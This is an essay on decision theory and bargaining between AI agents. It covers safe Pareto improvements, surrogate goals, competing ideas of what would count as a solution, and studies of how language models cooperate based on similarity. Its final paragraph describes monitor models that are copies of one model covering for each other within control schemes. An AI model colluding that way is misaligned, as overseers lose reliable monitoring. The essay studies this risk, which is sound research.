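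For this to work, each agent has to see the other's commitment in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each build a successor committed to demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes a while, both AIs may bind their successors before either learns that the other has done so.

An AI could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the other AI might see this exception and make a high demand, knowing that the first will back down. An AI that expects this may prefer a commitment with no exceptions, which brings back the risk that both will make incompatible commitments.

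### Safe Pareto improvements

The agenda mainly concerns reducing the damage when demands turn out to be incompatible. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. The agents try to make conflict less harmful, but keep bargaining as though it were as harmful as before. They don't have to agree on what would be fair.

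One way to do this is with a renegotiation program. If only one agent uses such a program, it acts as it originally would have. If both do, they still make their original demands. When those demands lead to conflict, each agent proposes outcomes that would be better for both, and they carry out one that both have proposed. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50% of the influence over it and the other demands 80%. Under their original programs, both would try to take over, and the second agent would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device.

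The players in the number game could add a similar clause to their commitments. If both have the clause and their numbers add up to more than 10, each changes its number to the most it could have received by giving way to the other. Two players who wrote 9 would each change to 1 and receive $1 instead of nothing. Neither player is worse off with the clause, whatever numbers they were going to write.

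Another method is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, which is a new goal intended to attract threats that would otherwise be directed at something it really values. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 from a company and threatens to destroy equipment worth $1,000,000, which would cost the blackmailer $10,000 to do. The company's AI negotiator gives in 70% of the time. The company now programs it to care about a store of meaningless data as much as it cares about the equipment, and the blackmailer can erase the data for $9,000. If the negotiator is just as likely to give in to the new threat, the blackmailer prefers to make it, because it is cheaper to carry out:

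| | Company's average loss | Blackmailer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to the equipment** | $307,000 | $4,000 |
| **Threat to the data** | $7,000 | $4,300 |

Both sides do better, although the company still pays as often as before. If the negotiator gave in less often to threats against the data, the blackmailer might go back to threatening the equipment. The small extra gain might also lead the blackmailer to raise its demand slightly.

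### When agents would agree to them

These comparisons hold the original demands fixed. But an agent that expects a clash to do less harm may demand more from the start, just as people with insurance may take greater risks. The clause in the number game has this effect. Here is what a player gets for writing 5 or 9, against another player who writes 1, 5 or 9:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 5 | Other writes 9 |
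|---|---|---|---|
| **Write 5, no clause** | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| **Write 9, no clause** | $9 | $0 | $0 |
| **Write 5, both have the clause** | $5 | $5 | $1 |
| **Write 9, both have the clause** | $9 | $5 | $1 |

Without the clause, a player who writes 9 risks losing the $5 it could have had, but with the clause, writing 9 is never worse than writing 5. If two players who would have written 5 foresee this and both write 9, each receives $1 instead of $5. The clause improves the result for every pair of numbers, but it can make both players worse off by changing which numbers they write.

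The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to agree to such a change only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two versions of this condition. Under the first, an agent's demands must be the same whether or not the other agent takes part. Under the second, which is stricter, the agent's expectation that the other will take part must not affect its demands. The players who raise their numbers from 5 to 9 because they expect the clause to apply would fail the second.

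Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use, since different fallbacks may favour different sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent individually prefers to use the same safe Pareto improvement. Like the clause in the number game, this improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. Each agent offers a set of fallback outcomes that are no better for the other agent than conceding would have been, so the other agent can't do better through conflict than by conceding.

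The proof makes assumptions about what the agents believe and whether they can verify what another agent would have done in different circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax these assumptions or understand them better, and to find out whether the incentives are weaker if one agent moves first. It also worries that agents might judge each other by rough signs, for fear that responding to details could let others exploit them. An agent that refuses to take part might then bargain more aggressively against the kinds of agents that usually take part.

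Oesterheld and Conitzer's original result is about people who have representatives negotiate for them. Under some mild assumptions, the people can give their representatives a modified game that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original game would, however the representatives play. But Oesterheld has pointed out that this comparison doesn't explain why people would choose the modified game over some third set of instructions.

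A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal cares about threats against it, so it has a reason not to provoke them with high demands. If it sets its demands first, it can expect later threats to target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has less reason to hold back. Agents may therefore still need to commit early, but to a way of limiting damage rather than to a demand.

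The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but it worries that they or their developers might first rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult anyone.

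The agenda includes tests of whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out these methods, guidance for AI companies on how to avoid ruling them out, and research on the remaining theoretical questions, some of which the organisation hopes to delegate to AI assistants. Its informal impression so far is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The organisation also warns that training AIs to avoid harmful commitments could make them too slow to adopt useful ones.

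## What would count as a solution

The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to have AI assistants do some of the remaining theoretical work. Somebody will then have to judge whether an assistant has solved the problem, but researchers have meant at least six different things by a solution.

### Six targets

Soares and Fallenstein want a precisely defined procedure that takes a description of an environment and of one agent in it, and returns the best action available to that agent. The procedure would serve as a definition, not as a program anyone could run on a real computer. They argue that people who can't state what finding the best decision means in theory are probably not ready to build AI that approximates it in practice. Testing alone doesn't reassure them. They mention a genetic algorithm from 2002 that would have evolved an oscillating circuit in simulation, but on real hardware turned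 the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

An agent can choose by listing its possible actions, working out the expected utility of each, and picking the action with the highest. This requires working out what would happen if it took an action it won't in fact take, which is hard. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts this probable damage against the best action, and may rank the poor one higher.

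CDT avoids this by ignoring whatever causes the action, but someone then has to specify what the action affects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that the recommended action can depend on this step. In their example, twins in a prisoner's dilemma run the same source code. If changing an agent's policy means changing what the code does on one machine, the twin's policy stays the same and the agent should defect. If it means changing what the code does everywhere, the twin's policy changes too and the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with this second, "logical" notion of cause, applied to decision rules instead of acts. So if a procedure takes a causal graph as its input, whoever drew the graph has already settled the disputed question.

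Another target is reflective stability, a goal of Yudkowsky's since early discussions on LessWrong. A theory is reflectively stable if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. CDT is not. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Newcomb's predictor will scan it on Tuesday. It would turn itself into a one-boxer before the scan, for the same reason that a CDT designer would build one. But if the predictor had already scanned it on Sunday, the agent would see no reason to change. It would therefore replace CDT with an odd theory under which it one-boxes only if the predictor scans it after the switch.

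EDT also fails, because before any letter arrives in XOR blackmail, an EDT homeowner can see that refusers lose less on average and would like to become one. A UDT agent already follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, so it sees nothing to gain from changing. But the same can be true of an agent with a bad prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent wouldn't replace its policy either, because it expects zero reward forever if it departs from its routine.

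A defender of CDT can also reject the standard. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz takes the usual view among philosophers that being irrational can be an advantage, for instance when a blackmailer leaves irrational people alone. On this view, an agent's wish to change its theory shows that other agents reward some dispositions, but doesn't show that the theory gives bad advice.

A less ambitious target is a guarantee about how well an agent will do against a stated class of opponents. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe one that Powers and Shoham had proposed for repeated games. A learning algorithm has to meet three conditions:

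- against any opponent in a chosen target class, it gets nearly the best possible payoff;
- against any other opponent, it gets nearly as much as it could guarantee itself;
- it does well against copies of itself.

Suppose the target class contains every opponent that uses the same probabilities in each round. In the format game, Row must then average nearly 2 against a Column that always uses A, nearly 1 against one that always uses B, and nearly 2/3 against anyone else. Powers and Shoham found an algorithm that provably meets all three conditions for this class in two-player games, and later work covered opponents who respond to recent moves and games with more players. Slepnev's claim that games have no best player doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm only has to be nearly best against opponents in the target class. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical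 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) seeks worst-case guarantees and counts Newcomb's problem among those where both CDT and EDT misrepresent the environment.

A solution could also be a convention, meaning a rule for every agent to adopt. Regan's co-operative utilitarianism and Slepnev's rule for players who share a goal are both examples. The theorist would provide the rule and a proof that a group following it does as well as it can.

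In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger writes that MIRI studies decision theory because confusion about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveals gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He says MIRI isn't trying to make sure that advanced AI systems are "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". Success would be an account that removes the confusion, even if no AI uses it.

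The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* contains some of the puzzles a solution would have to explain. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how many votes beyond their own a voter should expect to add to a candidate's total if similar people will vote alike. Demski answered that this depends on how strongly the voters' decisions correlate, and that forgetting some of what one knows usually makes the correlation much stronger. But he added that very few voters would change their minds because of decision theory, so those voters should mostly act as if they each control one vote.

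Scott Garrabrant of MIRI raised a more general puzzle. He was inclined to think that an updateless form of EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, but that a real agent can cause a catastrophe by pretending to be ideal. Demski expected better concepts to remove this paradox, because a proper ideal should give sound advice to agents with limited computing power. His model for such an ideal was logical induction, which has provable guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer.

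Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, would rather aim for continued inquiry than a fixed theory. In his comment under Demski's post, he wanted advanced agents to look for flaws in decision theories before relying on any of them. His *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019) explains that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that such a definition could itself be flawed. People can keep searching for flaws, but they can't be sure they have found them all. He therefore wants to ensure that a superintelligent AI could find and fix the flaws in its own theory. This would require either an AI that consults human philosophers or an algorithm for doing philosophy.

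A commenter objected that if we can't verify that an AI is free of flaws, we can't trust it to remove them. Dai guessed that mistakes about how to do philosophy are more likely to correct themselves than mistakes in decision theory. He thought people plausibly have a way of doing philosophy that could lead them to a correct one, but he doubted that human decision-making is close enough to a correct decision theory to do the same. Another commenter complained that the plan is circular, because we would need a safe AI to answer questions that we must answer before building one. Dai knew of no feasible alternative except a global agreement to delay advanced AI, which he thought unlikely. By 2023 he was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

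### Five agendas in multi-agent learning

Research on agents that learn in each other's company had a similar problem. Shoham and colleagues found that its authors pursued several goals without stating them, which made their results hard to compare. They separated five agendas:

| Agenda | Question | Test of success | Closest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | Can learning calculate properties of a game, such as an equilibrium? | A correct answer, found easily | The ideal procedure |
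| **Descriptive** | How do people, animals or organisations learn among other learners? | Agreement with their behaviour | None of the six |
| **Normative** | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | Nobody gains by changing rules | Reflective stability, for several agents |
| **Prescriptive, cooperative** | How should the controllers of one system adapt to each other? | The value they produce together, and its cost | A convention |
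| **Prescriptive, non-cooperative** | How should an agent learn in order to get a high reward? | Its reward against a stated class of opponents | A guarantee |

The computational agenda only loosely resembles Soares and Fallenstein's target. Both start from a description and return an answer, but an equilibrium of a game isn't yet advice to one player. The cooperative agenda matches the idea of a convention more closely, because the controllers can't depart from the algorithm their designer gives them.

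The descriptive agenda has a counterpart in philosophy. In *The End of Decision Theory*, Brian Weatherson argues that decision theory should describe how an idealised decider decides, because this helps to explain real behaviour. He doesn't think people should imitate idealised deciders, since much of what these deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us.

Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that multi-agent learning covers more than this game-theoretic picture. The five agendas also leave out Bensinger's and Dai's targets (an explanation and a method of inquiry), probably because Shoham and colleagues were asking what an algorithm for playing games should achieve.

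### Where the targets conflict

The programs that read each other's source code can be used to compare four of the targets. The payoffs are those of the strangers' prisoner's dilemma:

| | Points against a known CooperateBot (at most 5) | Can one player gain by switching if the others don't? | Worst result against any opponent | Points each if everyone submits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 5 | No | 1 | 1 |
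| **CooperateBot** | 3 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | No | 1 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | No | 1 | 3 |

The columns stand for four tests: the best action in a described world, stability, a guarantee, and a good convention. DefectBot passes the first three but fails the fourth, because everyone does badly if everyone submits it. The same conflict arises between strangers who can't read each other's code. An agent that defects against such strangers can have entirely accurate beliefs and no reason to change its theory, since nobody would notice the change.

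CooperateBot has the opposite problem. It makes a good convention, but an outsider who defects gets 5 points and leaves the follower with nothing. More careful conventions can have a similar weakness. For example, developers might agree that their agents will cooperate with any agent that an independent service rates as at least 80% similar. This works well if all agents follow the convention and the ratings are honest, but an outsider who forges a high rating can exploit everyone who follows it.

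PrudentBot passes all four tests, so there is at least one game where the targets don't conflict. But the first column involves only one opponent, and PrudentBot does worse against CliqueBot than another CliqueBot would. In bargaining, several conventions can pass. If X and Y both use Nash's rule, neither has a reason to switch alone, and the same is true if both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Guarantees can also conflict with cooperation. Game theorists measure an agent's regret by comparing its score with what it would have got from always taking one action, while holding the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose an agent cooperates with Tit for Tat for 100 rounds and gets 300 points. Tit for Tat cooperated every time. Against those same moves, always defecting would have scored 500, so the agent's regret is 200. A "no-regret" algorithm must bring average regret down to zero against any opponent,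 so it can't go on cooperating. But if the agent had defected throughout, Tit for Tat would have defected from the second round on, and the agent would have got only 104 points. Shoham and colleagues criticize the no-regret standard for this reason, though they credit it for stating what an algorithm has to achieve.

A safe policy can also be a poor way to win. Shoham and colleagues report that players who choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability never win tournaments. The winner of a 2005 competition in Toronto with 495 entrants said he read his competitors' minds.

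### Which targets involve several optimisers

Shoham and colleagues also give an example in which one agent's learning affects what the other learns:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row gets 1 more point from Down than from Up, whatever Column does. But if the game is repeated and Row always plays Down, Column learns to play Left, and Row gets 2 points a round. If Row always plays Up, Column learns to play Right, and Row gets 3. To choose well, Row has to consider how its moves affect what Column learns.

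A procedure that recommends the best action can deal with this if its description of the world includes Column's learning rule. Column is then part of a fixed environment, even though its behaviour changes. The problem is harder if Column uses the same procedure. The description of Row's world then contains the procedure itself, which has to return actions for Row and Column that make sense together. In the format game, it would have to choose between A and B, and so decide whose preference prevails. Soares and Fallenstein seem to accept that the procedure must do this. They write that game theory informs their work but doesn't define it, and that the procedure must find the best action in every setting, even where there is no clear boundary between agent and environment.

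Reflective stability involves other optimisers only if they can detect or respond to a change in the agent's theory. A guarantee against every possible opponent doesn't require an account of what opponents want, because it covers the worst they could do. Powers and Shoham's third condition requires the designer to think about several learners at once, because the algorithm has to do well against itself. A convention always concerns several agents, but their goals needn't conflict. For example, controllers of a single system don't have conflicting goals.

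Bensinger's account would have to cover several agents because his list of confusing issues includes coordination. Continued inquiry involves other agents mainly because of commitment races.

### Keeping the problems apart

In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski calls decision theory "a theory of rational constraints on subjective belief", which leaves agents free to believe and do what they like within those constraints. He hoped for a theory that would handle games as well, but someone who wants to separate decision theory from game theory can use the same description. On that view, a decision theory specifies what an agent should do given its beliefs about other agents. Wrong beliefs and incompatible goals are not failures of the theory, and have to be handled through contracts, courts, technical standards and bargaining.

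X and Y get nothing if one insists on Nash's rule and the other on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If, before they meet, both accept an arbitrator who will enforce only the outcome under Nash's rule, X demands 10 and Y demands 5, whichever of the four theories they follow. The arbitrator settles which rule they use, which a shared decision theory did not.

Some bargaining failures also have little to do with how agents choose. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni describes two agents who could avoid a fight by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning. Suppose the prize is $10. One agent claims an 80% chance of winning and wants $8, and the other thinks the chances are even and wants $5. If the second can't check whether the first is bluffing, they may fight. They need a way to verify each other's strength, which a better decision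 theory wouldn't provide.

DiGiovanni adds that a CDT agent can cooperate by submitting a program such as CliqueBot. He also thinks that problems like Newcomb's are rarer than people claim. Soares had argued that a job interview is an example, because a candidate who is going to act boldly already has a confident manner that the interviewer can see. DiGiovanni replies that a candidate who resolves to be bold causes that confident manner. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* takes separation furthest, claiming that moving the disputed cases out of decision theory leaves the recommendations unchanged.

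The first argument against separation is that someone has to appoint the arbitrator. X wants one who favours Nash's rule and Y wants one who favours the other rule, so choosing the arbitrator raises the same bargaining problem. They might settle it by appealing to a higher authority, but AIs racing to commit might have none. An agent also needs a decision theory to decide whether to join an institution, or to bind itself before the institution exists.

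A CDT agent can also commit only to what it foresees, and only while its commitment can still affect others. It will defect against a copy made before the agent had the chance to commit. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations often. DiGiovanni answers that an agent deciding on the spot to cooperate needs some further reason to think that the other's decision depends on its own. That reason is easy to supply for exact copies, but agents that merely resemble each other have to decide what their resemblance implies, and the four theories disagree about that. We therefore can't settle the agents' beliefs before choosing a decision theory.

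Separation looks most convincing for X and Y, where no theory of individual choice determines which rule to use. It looks least convincing for copies, since the theory they follow determines whether they cooperate. Researchers have begun to study the cases in between through experiments with language models.

### The decision theories of language models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

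Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in some of its written reasoning it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but, oddly, never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

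This is some evidence against separating decision theory from institutions. All the models received the same signal, but whether it led them to cooperate depended on how each model reasoned about it. Their reasoning suggests they were mostly trying to maximise their own payoffs. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, while appeals to the good of both players remained rare.

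Models that took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice still had to assume what it would do otherwise. Most assumed that it would defect, and a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the strangers' payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff at scores above 33% on the first assumption and above 71% on the second. Two models could therefore both reason like EDT agents and choose differently at a score of 50%.

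Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium, the similarity equilibrium, to describe such reasoning. Suppose all players follow the same strategy, and one considers switching. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. The players are in equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on this assumption. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, players must follow whatever common strategy is best for all of them.

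With the strangers' payoffs, mutual defection is a similarity equilibrium if *b* is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation is one if *b* is at least 2/3. Between those values, both players cooperate some of the time in equilibrium. At *b* = 0.6, for example, a cooperator who switched to always defecting would expect 2.6 points instead of 3, but a cooperator who switched to defecting a tenth of the time would expect slightly more than 3.

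Larger groups need much greater similarity for the same guarantee. Kundu and colleagues prove that in an equilibrium of this kind, no player's payoff falls short of what the best common strategy would give it by more than a fraction 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs, where *n* is the number of players. If *b* is 95%, the limit is 5% of that gap for two players and 62% for twenty. In their experiments, models were also much worse at cooperating on the basis of similarity when there were more than two players.

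The similarity scores were easy to misuse. It made little difference which benchmark Kundu and colleagues used to calculate them, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random noise. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they tended to rate each other as highly similar. A developer who wanted a convention for cooperation might welcome these results, but one who wanted a guarantee against hostile opponents would worry that those opponents could forge their scores.

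Other researchers ask models for their opinions about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues had reported the same trend in 2025. Such attitudes are hard to measure. In Emery Cooper's example, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But as Cooper points out, the question is obviously about other things too. A model that favoured EDT might still think that the assistant had no duty to warn the programmer.

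MacDermott and colleagues give two reasons for AI developers to care about a system's decision theory. People who delegate decisions to an AI need to know what good decisions are, and they need to anticipate how its design and training will affect its choices. Several proposals for controlling powerful AI have agents police one another, and rely on those agents defecting against each other. If two monitors are copies of one model and cooperate because they know they are alike, they may cover for each other. That would be better for both of them and worse for the people relying on them, so a developer has to decide whose payoffs a good convention should serve.
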